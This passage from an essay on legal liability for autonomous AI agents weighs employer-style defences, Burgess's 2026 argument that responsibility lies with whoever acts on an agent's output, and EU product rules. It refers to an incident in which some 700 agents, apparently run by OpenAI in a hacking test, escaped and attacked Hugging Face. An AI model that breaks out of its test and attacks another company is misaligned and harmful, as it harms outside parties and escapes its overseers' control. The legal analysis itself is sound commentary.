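The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious case for this argument, since OpenAI hadn't told its agents to break into another company. The argument shouldn't succeed, because an employee who leaves the job to do something else has their own purposes and can be sued for pursuing them, whereas the agents' aim presumably came from their training and the test they were in. The argument would also closely resemble the defence that AB 316 abolished in California. OpenAI could still try to show that nobody could have foreseen the attack,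 though this would be hard because it was testing hacking ability.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) responds to reports of such escapes. Burgess isn't a lawyer, and he starts from a theory of cooperation he has used to design software. In his view, no one can make promises on behalf of anyone else, so responsibility lies with whoever accepts a result and acts on it. He argues that although the model generates a letter, the program around the model sends it, and the program's owner is ultimately responsible. He can imagine the law treating an AI agent at first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

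His principle is a good answer to a firm that blames the model for a letter the firm allowed to go out. But he adds that users take on the risk by agreeing to terms and conditions, often with little thought, which is much less fair to them. By contrast, the European directive doesn't let manufacturers use contract terms to escape liability to an injured person.

The comparison with a minor also has limits. Suing or punishing a child makes more sense as the child grows up and acquires an income, a reputation and a future to lose. An AI agent can become far more capable without acquiring any of these. Hugging Face could recover nothing from the 700 agents that attacked it, however capable they were, and would have to claim against the company that ran them.
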